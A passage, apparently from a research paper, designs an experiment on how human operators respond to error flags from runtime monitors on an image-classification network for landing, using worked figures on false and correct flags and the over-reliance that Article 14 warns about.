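Such an experiment would need to report separately how often people accept correct flags and how often they override false ones, as the landing results show. Out of 1,000 images, the three monitors together would correctly reject 97 errors and wrongly reject 311 correct results. An operator who dismissed every flag would be right in 76% of the flagged cases but would let through all 97 errors. One who accepted every flag would catch the errors but lose the 311 correct results. The first operator would score higher on overall accuracy,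 while the second might score higher in a survey of trust.

The test should also include the 592 images that the monitors would accept, 105 of which the network would get wrong. If explanations made operators more confident in the monitors, they might check unflagged images less carefully, which is the over-reliance that Article 14 warns about. Comparing operators who see no flags, flags alone, and flags with explanations would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the flag. The test images should contain a realistic share of unfamiliar inputs, because operators who see one in every two images may respond differently from those who see one a month.
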